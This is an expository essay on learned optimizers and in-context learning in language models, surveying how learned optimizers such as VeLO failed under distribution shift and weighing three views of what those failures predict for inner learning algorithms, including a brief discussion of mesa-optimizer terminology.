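# What the failures of learned optimizers reveal about the robustness of inner learning algorithms

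## Learned optimizers and in-context learners

A learned optimizer is a neural network that trains other neural networks. It replaces the usual hand-written update rule, and it gets its own weights from earlier training on many practice problems. In in-context learning, a large language model takes a few worked examples from its prompt and applies the same pattern to a new case, with no change to its weights. In both cases, training has produced an algorithm that itself learns. Learned optimizers are small, and researchers can test them on any problem they like. The learning algorithms inside language models are much harder to study, so the failures of learned optimizers could serve as evidence about them. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the two are.

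### From gradient descent to a learned update rule

Training a neural network means choosing its weights, often millions or billions of numbers, so that a loss comes out low. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on some data. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a little the opposite way, recomputes the gradient on a fresh batch of data, and repeats this for thousands of steps. If φ(t) stands for the weights at step t, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient, the rule is

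φ(t+1) = φ(t) − α ∇L(φ(t))

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A tiny α wastes time. A large one makes the weights overshoot, and the loss can climb instead of falling. Adam, the usual default among hand-designed optimizers, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight.

A learned optimizer swaps the term α∇L for the output of a neural network f. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, write the update as

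φ(t+1) = φ(t) − f(z(t); θ)

θ stands for the optimizer's own weights, and z(t) contains the training statistics that f takes as input. These normally include the current gradient, the current weights of the model being trained and several running averages of past gradients. Some designs add the loss and the fraction of training already done. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) includes both so that its optimizer can detect a diverging run and learn its own schedule of step sizes.

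The network f is usually tiny because it has to run for every weight at every step. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) starts from a design in which f takes 39 numbers per weight as input, passes them through two hidden layers of four units each, and has 197 parameters in total. It outputs a direction d and a magnitude m, and the weight moves by 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · m). The same network serves every weight, so anyone can attach it to a model of any size, though it may not work on that model.

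Other designs give the network less freedom. The optimizer in Choi, Maulana and Jung's (2026) *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time. Its 37,389-parameter network only sets how much of each average goes into the step, so every update is a blend of gradients the run has already produced. The design of the 197-parameter network has no such restriction and allows it to step uphill.

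### Meta-training

The search for a good θ goes by the name of meta-training. A task, in this setting, is a whole training problem: a dataset, a loss and a network with its starting weights. Meta-training looks for the θ that gives the lowest loss, averaged over tasks and over the steps of each run:

minimize over θ: E_task [ (1/T) Σ_{t=1…T} L_task(φ(t)) ]

T is the horizon, the number of update steps in one run. The sum depends on the optimizer's weights θ only through each φ(t), which f produced. Averaging over all the steps rewards an optimizer for making progress early. Some researchers score only the final loss instead.

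In the version that Moudgil and colleagues use, each cycle starts with the program drawing a task, such as classifying images of clothing shrunk to 8×8 pixels. The program rescales the small network's starting weights by a random factor so that the optimizer does not come to depend on one scale. It makes several copies of the optimizer, adds slightly different random noise to θ in each, and lets each copy train the network for 50 steps. It then compares the losses and shifts θ towards the copies that did better. The runs continue from where they stopped, 50 steps at a time, until they reach a horizon somewhere between 100 and 2,000 steps, and then a new task begins. Celo2's training ran for 100,000 iterations over four image datasets and took only 4.5 hours on a GPU.

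The random noise replaces backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, because backpropagation works badly over a long training run. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, show why with an optimizer that has a single learned number, the learning rate α. The derivative of the final loss with respect to α contains a product of factors (I − αH), one for nearly every step, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If these factors stretch some direction by 10% per step, 100 steps stretch it about 14,000-fold. Cutting the run into short windows limits this growth but biases the gradient. When Metz and colleagues started Adam's learning rate near its best value and tuned it with very short windows, it moved away from that value. Perturbing θ at random and comparing the results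 avoids differentiating through the run and averages over the jagged parts of the loss landscape, but the resulting gradient estimate is noisy and takes many trial runs.

### Learning from a prompt

Given the prompt (1, 3), (2, 6), (5, 15), (7, ?), a person sees that y is three times x and answers 21. A capable language model will give the same answer without any change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes two nested loops. The outer loop is ordinary training, which changes the weights slowly over a huge body of text. The inner loop, which the paper calls "in-context learning", happens within a single pass through the network as it processes a prompt. The paper deliberately leaves open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognizes one from its training.

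Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) tested this in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They used a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, but trained it on numbers instead of text. For each prompt they drew a random linear rule f and random inputs x (each a list of 20 numbers), and trained the model to predict each output from its input and the input-output pairs before it. With 40 pairs in the prompt, the trained model's error on new rules was 0.0006. The model was fitting each new rule from the prompt, since recalling the best match among the 32 million rules used in training would have left an error of about 0.2.

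Their training objective can sit directly under the one for learned optimizers:

Learned optimizer: minimize over θ: E_task [ (1/T) Σ_{t=1…T} L_task(φ(t)) ]

In-context learner: minimize over θ: E_prompt [ (1/(k+1)) Σ_{i=0…k} ℓ( M_θ(P_i), f(x_{i+1}) ) ]

M_θ is the transformer, P_i is the prompt with its first i pairs and the next input, and ℓ measures the error of the prediction. In both cases, the outer average runs over tasks, since each prompt has its own hidden rule. The inner average runs over progress within one task, counted in update steps for the optimizer and in examples for the transformer. The parameters θ determine how each one learns. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, call this "learning a learning algorithm". They point out that ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, would also count as an in-context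 learner. The transformer is unusual because its method was found by optimization over prompts rather than designed by a person.

Neither objective contains a term for tasks outside the training distribution, so two algorithms can score equally well in training and behave completely differently on other tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes small transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. Some identified which known process had produced the prompt, while others estimated the process from scratch. Only the second method works on processes that were absent from training.

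### Where the resemblance stops

Engineers build a learned optimizer to optimize, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next piece of text and acquires the ability to learn from a prompt as a by-product. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) reproduced this on a small scale, with transformers that acquired a learning procedure from next-step prediction alone. They describe in-context learning in experiments like Garg's as "forced" by the training regime, which seems fair. A transformer trained explicitly on prompts made of regression problems falls between GPT-3 and a learned optimizer. An inner algorithm that arises as a by-product also need not resemble the gradient descent that produced it. *From Frege to chatGPT*, a 2024 paper on compositionality, notes that it may have a different learning rate, updating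 procedure and built-in biases.

The two also differ in what they change and for how long. A learned optimizer changes weights over thousands of steps. In one test, Celo2 ran for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest run in meta-training. Each step starts from where the last one ended, so *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) can express the error at a late step as a sum of all the earlier errors, each carried forward and perhaps amplified. An in-context learner leaves the weights alone and changes only its activations, the temporary values that the network computes while processing a prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes the examples in the prompt as temporary training data. The activations pass through a fixed number of layers, 12 in the transformer of Garg and colleagues and 96 in GPT-3. A longer prompt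 supplies more examples to each layer but adds no layers, although a model that writes out its reasoning and then rereads it does get extra passes. If learned optimizers break because small errors compound over thousands of steps, a 96-layer network has far fewer chances to break in that way, and also far fewer to correct a poor start.

Learned optimizers and in-context learners also differ in the information they receive, which may be the difference that gets the least attention. Backpropagation computes a learned optimizer's gradient from a loss that a person chose, so however badly f uses the gradient, the optimizer always has correct local information about which way is downhill on the right objective. A prompt contains neither a loss nor a gradient. The pairs (1, 3), (2, 6), (5, 15) fit y = 3x, but they also fit infinitely many curves that give some other answer at 7, so the criterion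 for a good fit has to come from whatever training left in the weights. On the hypothesis of von Oswald and colleagues, the transformer builds a temporary model of the sequence in its activations and reduces an error measure on it, and training supplied both the error measure and the procedure for reducing it. An in-context learner can therefore be very good at reducing its error measure even when that measure is the wrong one.

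### Mesa-optimizers

The terminology for that possibility is confusing. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer. The training process that produced it is the base optimizer, and the objective of that process is the base objective. The objective that the model uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. They worry that the two objectives may diverge outside the training distribution.

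Despite the title of their paper, Hubinger and colleagues state that meta-learned optimizers are not what they mean by learned optimization. A learned optimizer is trained to optimize, whereas a mesa-optimizer arises because search helps with some other task. Von Oswald and colleagues apply the term "mesa-optimizer" to the learning procedure they found in transformers, which fits better. But whether a system is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so, and a transformer could match least squares on every test without minimizing anything internally. "Inner learning algorithm" is therefore the safer name for the general case. It means a learning procedure that training produced and that the model carries out when it runs, whether or not it involves search.

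### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data or tasks a system was trained on and those it is used on. Zhang and colleagues formally distinguish covariate shifts from task shifts in prompts. Suppose every training prompt has inputs between −1 and 1 and a rule y = wx, with a slope w between −5 and 5. A prompt with inputs around 50 and a slope of 3 is a covariate shift, because the inputs are outside the training range but the rule is not. A prompt with inputs between −1 and 1 and a slope of 40, or with the rule y = x², is a task shift.

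Task shifts are harder to separate from input shifts for learned optimizers. A new architecture or dataset is a task shift, but it nearly always changes the size and spread of the gradients, which are the optimizer's inputs. A run may also continue past the point where meta-training always stopped, even if the task is familiar. Meta-generalization is how well a learned algorithm copes with tasks unlike those of its meta-training. Harrison and colleagues report that learned optimizers have often been bad at it, to the point of diverging when a run goes on for too long.

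Language models constantly receive unfamiliar tasks in their prompts. Should we expect their inner learning algorithms to fail on these tasks the way learned optimizers have failed?

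## How learned optimizers have failed

The main failures of learned optimizers are not in dispute, and most were reported in the papers that introduced the optimizers. They vary widely in severity. In the worst cases a run diverges, meaning that the loss climbs instead of falling. A run can also stagnate, with the loss stuck well above what other optimizers reach. Often, though, the learned optimizer trains the network reasonably well but loses its advantage, so that Adam would have done as well or better.

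Nearly all of the experiments below date from 2016 to 2023. They are old by this field's standards, and later designs have removed some of the failures.

### The first designs

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, meta-trained an optimizer on a single task, which was to train a network with one hidden layer of 20 units for 100 steps to recognize handwritten digits. The optimizer was a small recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. On that task it clearly beat Adam and the other hand-designed optimizers, even though the researchers had tuned the learning rate of each one. It kept its lead when they doubled the number of hidden units, added a second hidden layer, or extended the run to 200 steps.

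Then they changed the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. They replaced the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, with the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. The optimizer no longer worked. Its only input was the gradients, and changing the activation function changes how they behave over a run, even though it looks to a person like a smaller change than doubling the network.

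Two hundred steps is still a very short run. Lv, Jiang and Li (2017), in *Learning Gradient Descent*, rebuilt the optimizer and found that its loss rose dramatically on much longer ones. They also gave a simple example of how an optimizer can specialize too much. Suppose that every task in meta-training is a bowl, f(φ) = λ‖φ‖², with the same steepness λ. The gradient is 2λφ, so the best possible rule is to divide the gradient by 2λ and step by that amount, which reaches the bottom in one go. On a bowl with a different steepness λ′, the same rule gives

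φ(t+1) = (1 − λ′/λ) φ(t)

If the new bowl is three times as steep, the factor is −2, and each step lands on the opposite side of the bowl, twice as far from the bottom. If the new bowl is a hundred times flatter, the factor is 0.99, and each step covers only 1% of the remaining distance. An optimizer that has memorized a single step size can therefore diverge on one new task and barely progress on another.

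To address this, Lv and colleagues multiplied the weights in each meta-training task by random factors, from about 1/20 to 20, so that no single step size would work everywhere. (Celo2 randomly rescales starting weights for the same purpose.) They also divided each gradient by a running average of its past size, as Adam does, before passing it to the optimizer. Meta-training still used only 100-step runs, yet the new optimizer was still reducing the loss after 10,000 steps, though slightly less well than some hand-designed optimizers. It also worked on deeper networks and on convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Within a year, these changes had largely removed what had seemed a basic limitation, at least on small networks. However, *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (2024) still describes learned optimizers, especially recurrent ones, as often generalizing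 badly beyond the number of steps used in their training.

In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) tried to build an optimizer that could handle both new architectures and long runs. They meta-trained it on small artificial problems, such as two-dimensional test functions, quadratic bowls and simple classifiers on random data, with run lengths drawn at random. None of these problems involved deep networks, but the optimizer roughly matched Adam on small deep networks. The researchers then tried using it to train two large image classifiers, Inception V3 and ResNet V2, on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories.

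For the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, the learned optimizer kept pace with hand-designed optimizers tuned for those networks. After that it stopped making useful progress. The loss rose again late in training, and on Inception V3 it approached a constant of about 6.5. If that figure is an ordinary cross-entropy loss, the network was hardly better than one that guesses uniformly among the 1,000 categories, which would have a loss of about 6.9.

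The run-length settings that Wichrowska and colleagues give imply that meta-training runs averaged about 12,750 steps. The breakdown therefore came at around the length where meta-training runs had begun to become less common. But the ImageNet networks were also far larger than any used in meta-training, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of run length and network size.

### Width, batch size and amount of data

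In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) meta-trained an optimizer on about 6,000 tasks. They then used it to train small, fully connected networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. In separate sweeps, they varied the layer width, the batch size (the number of examples used to compute each gradient) and the number of training examples. As a baseline, they ran Adam at eight learning rates.

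Without any tuning, the optimizer matched the best of the eight Adam runs at widths and batch sizes just outside its meta-training range. On CIFAR-10, however, it diverged when widths and batch sizes moved further outside that range. Its performance also fell faster than Adam's as the amount of training data shrank.

They also tested the optimizer on two tasks that were less like those in meta-training. On a 35-layer ImageNet classifier, it did slightly worse than hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates. They then used it to train new learned optimizers from scratch, which was unlike any task in its meta-training. This worked about as well as their usual Adam setup for 10,000 steps, the length of the meta-training runs, but the results got worse after that. In this test, running past the meta-training length hurt performance more than the unfamiliar type of task did.

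### VeLO

In 2022 Metz and colleagues tried to solve these problems with scale. They meta-trained a learned optimizer called VeLO for about four weeks on up to about 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, using roughly 4,000 TPU-months of compute in total. The tasks covered most of the kinds of network common at the time, including transformers, convolutional networks and other learned optimizers. For each block of weights in the model being trained, VeLO uses a recurrent network with 512 units to generate the weights of a much smaller network, which computes the updates. The user supplies the planned number of training steps but no learning rate.

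Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 benchmark tasks, each small enough to run on a single chip in under an hour. VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks, more than four times as fast on about half, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. They also ran 1,000 tuning trials per task for NAdamW, a variant of Adam with more settings to adjust. A single VeLO run beat the best of those trials on more than 85% of the tasks.

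These tasks were similar to the ones used in meta-training, but VeLO also did well on some dissimilar ones. Without any tuning, it matched or beat the usual optimizers at reconstructing 3D scenes from photographs, detecting objects in images, and training a transformer with 200 million parameters to play 46 Atari games. VeLO generalizes to some extent, so its failures are more informative than those of an optimizer meta-trained on one small network.

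Metz and colleagues say VeLO fails whenever it does not perform comparably to a tuned baseline. They call this "a high bar", since VeLO itself gets no tuning, and in some of the failures they list, VeLO loses only narrowly to a heavily tuned competitor. In other cases the competitor was not tuned either, so the high bar does not explain the failure.

### Larger models

VeLO performed worse relative to other optimizers on models above about 500 million parameters. On vision transformers, which classify images, it matched or beat Adam at the smaller sizes, began to fall behind at about 300 million parameters, and was clearly behind at 650 million. This was a mild failure, because the version of Adam used for comparison had learning-rate schedules and other additions that researchers had tuned by hand for over a year.

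VeLO had more trouble with language models, even at a smaller size. On a transformer with 100 million parameters and 20 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), many runs diverged. Metz and colleagues traced this to activations that grew without limit until the computer could no longer represent them precisely. They think the growth probably appeared because the runs were so much larger than VeLO's meta-training tasks. They stopped it with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. VeLO then beat a tuned Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer, on small batches but lost to it on very large ones. Weight decay also added a setting that the user has to tune, and VeLO was designed to avoid such tuning.

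The largest test was a single training run of a language model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. VeLO was unstable even with weight decay. It did worse than Adafactor at equal numbers of steps, although Adafactor was untuned and used batches a quarter of the size. Nearly all of VeLO's meta-training tasks had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than 1/300 as many as this model.

### Longer runs

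For most of VeLO's meta-training, runs lasted at most 20,000 steps, and the optimizer did poorly on long runs. Metz and colleagues then raised the maximum to 200,000 steps, which slowed meta-training considerably but "dramatically improved" the results on long runs. VeLO still lost ground to other optimizers as runs approached the new maximum, and lost more beyond it.

The clearest example is a graph network, which processes nodes and the links between them, trained to predict the energies of crystals. With 46,000 steps, VeLO did better than the tuned baseline did with 184,000, and it remained far more effective up to about 150,000. With 200,000 steps or more, VeLO produced a worse model than it did in a shorter run. Graph networks were also absent from VeLO's meta-training, which may have contributed. On a different graph-network task, from the MLCommons benchmark for training algorithms,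 VeLO ranked around the middle of 20 Adam runs with different settings, its worst result on the benchmark's six tasks.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by taking fewer steps with larger batches, as Metz and colleagues did in one experiment to stay within VeLO's range. In 2026, Huang and colleagues addressed long runs directly by using learned optimizers to train a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 19,074 steps. That model is about the size of the one on which VeLO first diverged, though it was trained on only 2.5 billion tokens. They tried seven learning rates for each learned optimizer, so their comparison does not depend on VeLO's aim of avoiding tuning altogether.

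### Resumed runs and trained starting weights

People often take a finished model and train it further, on more data or on a different task. VeLO's meta-training had no examples of this. Every run began from random weights and stopped at the planned number of steps. Metz and colleagues tried four ways of continuing a finished run:

- Naive continuation keeps VeLO's internal state and lets the step count run past the planned total.
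- A full reset clears the internal state and treats the continuation as a new run.
- Resetting the steps keeps the internal state but sets the step count back to zero and the planned total to the length of the continuation.
- Increasing the steps keeps the internal state and raises the planned total to cover both parts.

They compared these methods on 620 tasks, each with 20,000 total steps and a break at a random point, on average halfway. Naive continuation gave the worst final loss in 52% of tasks, and in the runs they looked at individually it tended to diverge slowly. A full reset was the next worst, often causing a large jump in the loss followed by a slow and incomplete recovery. Increasing the steps was the best of the four methods in 49% of tasks.

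An uninterrupted run beat that last method in only 54% of tasks. Most of the harm from naive continuation therefore seems to come from one input, the step count, taking a value it never had in meta-training. Once the researchers corrected that input, VeLO could usually continue from where it had stopped.

VeLO performed worse on weights that a different optimizer had trained. The loss jumped immediately, much as it did after a full reset. This may be related to the schedule VeLO learned in meta-training, which raises the step size quickly at the start of a run and then lowers it gradually. Large early steps can easily ruin trained weights, though they do little harm to random ones.

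### Reinforcement learning

VeLO's meta-training included no reinforcement learning tasks, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. Metz and colleagues tested it on a standard task of this kind, in which a network controls a simulated four-legged robot and is rewarded for moving right. They computed the gradients in two ways. With PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the robot learned to walk, but its reward was considerably lower than with Adam on default settings. With evolution strategies, the random-perturbation method used in VeLO's meta-training, the robot only learned to stand in place.

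The network that controlled the robot had just four layers of 32 units, so its size cannot explain the failure. A strong baseline cannot explain it either, since Adam was untuned here.

### An independent test of VeLO

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four tasks from a later version of MLCommons: classifying ImageNet photographs, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting ad clicks, and predicting molecular properties with a graph network. They compared it with Adam, two variants of Adam, and two forms of gradient descent with momentum, all on default settings. Each of their three conclusions contradicts a claim made for VeLO.

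They found, first, that VeLO does have a setting that needs tuning, the planned number of steps. They ran it once with the number of steps that would fit into the benchmark's time limit and once with 75% of that number. With the full number, VeLO reached the target for training loss on the molecule task but not on the advertising task. With 75%, the results were reversed, so neither choice was better overall. This fits with Metz and colleagues' earlier finding that VeLO's loss drops sharply just before the planned end of a run, which means the stated length has a large effect on when VeLO makes its progress.

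Rezk and colleagues also concluded that VeLO does not consistently find better solutions. After a fixed number of steps, it had the lowest training loss of the six optimizers only on the molecule task. On ImageNet, its training loss was 0.105, compared with 0.047 for Adam. On validation data, which is not used for training, VeLO had the lowest loss of the six on ImageNet and the highest on the molecule task.

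Finally, VeLO was not faster. Adam reached all four training targets within the time limit, while VeLO reached only one. The targets were demanding, and both forms of gradient descent with momentum missed all four. VeLO did better on the validation targets, even though its meta-training had targeted the training loss. It reached three, NAdamW two and Adam one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this is because VeLO lowered the training loss less. On several of these tasks, pushing the training loss as low as possible makes the validation loss worse.

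These results greatly weaken the case for replacing Adam with VeLO, but they are weaker evidence about distribution shift. Rezk and colleagues say they chose the four tasks to be close to VeLO's meta-training, yet they partly attribute the poor results to weak generalization to the benchmark, so it is hard to say how much of a shift the tasks really were. How well VeLO does also depends heavily on what it is compared with. In this test, it had the best training loss on the molecule task, which uses a graph network. In the original paper, which compared VeLO with 20 different settings of Adam, its worst MLCommons result was on a similar task.

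VeLO's dependence on the planned number of steps disproves the claim that it has no settings to tune, but this weakness is not unique to learned optimizers. In Rezk and colleagues' comparison, Adam and its two variants used a learning-rate schedule that also depends on the planned length of the run, so a wrong length would affect them too.

### Hand-designed optimizers can overfit too

Researchers usually compare a learned optimizer on an unfamiliar task with a hand-designed one tuned for that task. In *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers* (March 2022), Metz, Freeman and colleagues asked how a hand-designed optimizer performs when its settings also come from other tasks.

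They meta-trained several kinds of learned optimizer on a single task, training a small network to classify images of clothing, and then tried each one on four other tasks. One was the 197-parameter design that Celo2 later built on. The results were generally poor and depended more on the details of meta-training than on the design of the optimizer. In two runs that they followed closely, the 197-parameter optimizer at first improved on both the clothing task and an unfamiliar CIFAR-10 task, beating hand-designed optimizers on both. As meta-training went on, it kept improving on clothing but got worse on CIFAR-10, which they call meta-overfitting. Some learned optimizers switched back and forth during meta-training between handling an unfamiliar task well and diverging on it.

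They then repeated the exercise with a version of NAdamW that has eight settings. They drew settings at random, kept those that worked best on the clothing task, and tried them on the same four tasks. On two of these, an ImageNet classifier and a network that compresses and reconstructs images, they saw signs of the same meta-overfitting. A more thorough search on the clothing task gave settings that worked less well on these two. On the CIFAR-10 task and a small language model, settings that were better for the clothing task continued to be better.

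Tuning eight numbers for one task can therefore be enough to hurt performance on another. Any method fitted to one set of tasks can be expected to lose some of its lead on others, so a loss of advantage alone is weak evidence of a problem specific to learned algorithms. Divergence is stronger evidence, because Metz and colleagues describe it in the learned optimizers but found only a decline in performance when they tested NAdamW.

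The table sorts the failures by the kind of shift.

| Optimizer | Shift | What happened | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2016 | Sigmoid to ReLU | Optimizer no longer worked | Breakdown, exact form not reported |
| The same optimizer, rebuilt by Lv and colleagues | Runs much longer than 200 steps | Loss rose dramatically | Divergence |
| Wichrowska and colleagues, 2017 | ImageNet classifiers, beyond 10,000–20,000 steps | Progress stopped and the loss rose again | Stagnation after a rise in loss |
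| Metz and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 networks far outside the meta-training range | Optimizer diverged after doing well closer to the range | Divergence |
| Metz and colleagues, 2020 | Smaller datasets | Performance fell faster than Adam's | Loss of advantage |
| VeLO | Vision transformer with 650 million parameters | Fell behind heavily tuned Adam | Loss of advantage |
| VeLO | Language model with 100 million parameters | Many runs diverged until the researchers added weight decay | Divergence, fixable |
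| VeLO | Language model with 8 billion parameters | Unstable and worse than untuned Adafactor | Instability and loss of advantage |
| VeLO | 200,000 steps or more on a graph network | Worse results than from shorter runs | Loss of advantage, then absolute decline |
| VeLO | Naive continuation of a finished run | Worst of four methods in 52% of 620 tasks | Slow divergence, largely fixable |
| VeLO | Weights trained by another optimizer | Immediate jump in the loss | Sudden rise in loss |
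| VeLO | Reinforcement learning with PPO | Robot walked, but with less reward than under Adam | Loss of advantage |
| VeLO | Reinforcement learning with evolution strategies | Robot only stood in place | Stagnation |
| VeLO, tested by Rezk and colleagues | Four MLCommons tasks | Reached one training target of four, against Adam's four | Loss of advantage |
| NAdamW, tuned on one task | Four other tasks | Signs of meta-overfitting on two | Loss of advantage |

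## Three views of what these failures predict

Researchers who agree that these failures happened can still disagree about what they mean for in-context learning. One view, which can be called the structure view, is that training fits an algorithm to its training tasks, so in-context learners will fail as learned optimizers did unless someone designs them to be robust. On the breadth view, learned optimizers failed because they were trained on too few kinds of task, and a model trained on enough variety will acquire a learning algorithm that works almost anywhere. On the weak-analogy view, learned optimizers failed for reasons specific to them, and language models may mostly use a prompt to recognize a task they already know.

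James Harrison, Luke Metz and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein wrote the 2022 paper that comes closest to the structure view. That same year, all three helped write the VeLO paper and another paper that together make the best case for the breadth view, so the three views do not belong to rival camps. Their papers deal with optimizers and fairly small transformers, so extending the arguments to language models is mostly an inference.

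### The structure view

1. Training selects an algorithm only for its results on the training tasks.
2. Many algorithms do equally well on those tasks, and some of them fail badly elsewhere. Training does nothing to rule these out.
3. Hand-designed algorithms cope with unfamiliar tasks because of their structure. Gradient descent with a small enough step, for example, goes downhill on any smooth loss.
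4. A standard transformer has no comparable property. Nothing in its design ensures that its predictions will fit the examples in an unfamiliar prompt.
5. In-context learners will therefore break under distribution shift much as learned optimizers have, unless their designers build in such a property.

Harrison and colleagues say something close to the third premise about optimizers. They call "inherent" robustness "critical to achieving broadly applicable optimizers", and by it they mean an optimizer's ability to handle new tasks without any meta-training aimed at generalization. They concede that varying the tasks and run lengths in meta-training also helps. They object to doing this on a large scale because it is expensive, typically taking weeks of computation on hardware worth millions of dollars, which is a weaker objection than saying it cannot work.

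The fourth and fifth premises are inferences. The closest Harrison and colleagues come to in-context learning is a remark about few-shot learning, where a system makes predictions from a small amount of data. Early methods used black-box recurrent networks. Later methods, which Harrison and colleagues describe as highly successful, had gradient descent, Bayesian inference or some other known algorithm built in.

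If robustness depends on built-in structure, language models look more vulnerable than learned optimizers. Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), places both on a continuum from strong built-in structure to reliance on the training distribution. A prompt supplies no gradient, so a black-box in-context learner has to acquire its whole learning procedure from training.

Two optimizers from 2026 strengthen the case. Moudgil and colleagues gave Celo2 a simple normalized design, and it stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the scale of its meta-training tasks. VeLO was meta-trained with far more compute and on far more varied tasks, but it struggled on smaller models than that. Choi and colleagues meta-trained their gradient-blending optimizer on runs of 160 steps, and it still worked on language models over 100,000 steps. Neither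 result isolates the effect of structure. Celo2's meta-training, for example, also added variety by randomly changing the tasks.

A similar pattern appears in systems that choose or steer optimization algorithms. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) cites an evaluation by Ma and colleagues in which several learned methods failed on problems unlike those they were trained on, while classical algorithms stayed robust. The paper also cites work that attributes such overfitting to the limited diversity of standard benchmarks, as the breadth view does.

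### The breadth view

1. An algorithm found by training reflects the range of its training tasks.
2. When that range is narrow, a network can do well by memorizing the tasks or by learning to tell them apart. As the tasks become more numerous and varied, these shortcuts stop working, and a general learning procedure does better.
3. Learned optimizers met a narrow range of tasks in meta-training, mostly small networks and short runs.
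4. Their failures therefore reveal the limits of those tasks, and do not show that learned algorithms in general are fragile.
5. The text used to train language models contains a far wider range of tasks than any learned optimizer has met.
6. Language models should therefore acquire more general learning algorithms, and their remaining failures should shrink as the training data becomes more varied.

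Metz and colleagues end the VeLO paper with a section called "Meta-Learned Algorithms are the Future". They argue that, given enough compute and data, learned algorithms can beat even the best-motivated hand-designed ones. They expect learned algorithms to eventually replace all the hand-designed parts of machine learning, including loss functions and training curricula. But they estimate that learning an update rule takes around 100 million times as much compute as most supervised learning.

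They also explain why variety is hard to get. Text and images can be gathered from the internet, but there is no standard way to collect training tasks, and each one takes a lot of compute to run. VeLO's tasks came from a program that randomly drew a type of network, a dataset, a loss and a set of layer sizes, then sometimes altered the result, for example by changing the numerical precision. To save compute, the program chose quick tasks more often than slow ones. One of VeLO's strengths is its efficient use of very large batches, but Metz and colleagues found that this did not carry over to transformers with 100 million parameters. They suggested that these models were too far outside the meta-training distribution.

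The argument for in-context learners comes from Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They write that because black-box models have so little built-in structure, one can expect them to generalize only after meta-training on a suitably broad range of tasks, which makes breadth a necessary condition. They also argue that breadth can be sufficient if the model is large enough, based on experiments in which transformers trained on many altered versions of one image dataset learned to classify images from other datasets. They mention large language models and ask what would let such models learn from a wide range of demonstrations, but the fifth and sixth premises go beyond what they tested.

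Kirsch and colleagues also set a standard for success. A model that has learned only to identify tasks improves with more examples only on tasks very similar to those in its training, whereas a general-purpose learning algorithm also improves on significantly different tasks. The error on an unfamiliar task therefore has to keep falling as the prompt supplies more examples, and one correct answer is not enough evidence.

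The breadth view is too vague about what counts as "varied" training. VeLO was meta-trained on about a thousand times as many tasks as Metz and colleagues' 2020 optimizer, and it still failed on large models and long runs. Defenders of the breadth view can plausibly reply that the extra tasks were too similar in size and length. But if every failure counts as proof that training was not varied enough, no result could refute the view. Its defenders need to say in advance which kinds of variety matter for which kinds of shift.

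Training on a wider range of functions may also fail to produce a general learning algorithm. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, suggest that broad coverage of functions in the training data is critical to in-context learning, and may matter more than any built-in tendency to generalize. That supports the first premise, but a model could cover more and more functions without acquiring an algorithm that works on the rest. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes models whose behaviour matches the best strategy either for the exact training tasks or for the wider distribution they were drawn from. Even the broader strategy is optimal for a particular distribution, and may fail on tasks from outside it.

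Varied text also may not provide varied practice at learning. Pages about French history and car repair differ greatly, but predicting the next word on either may depend more on stored knowledge than on working out a new rule. The fifth premise requires text in which the earlier part teaches a pattern that the later part uses.

### The weak-analogy view

1. Learned optimizers break largely because of features that in-context learners lack or have to a much smaller degree. Examples are short meta-training runs and errors that compound over thousands of steps.
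2. A language model given examples in a prompt often recognizes a task it met in training, and learns little that is new.
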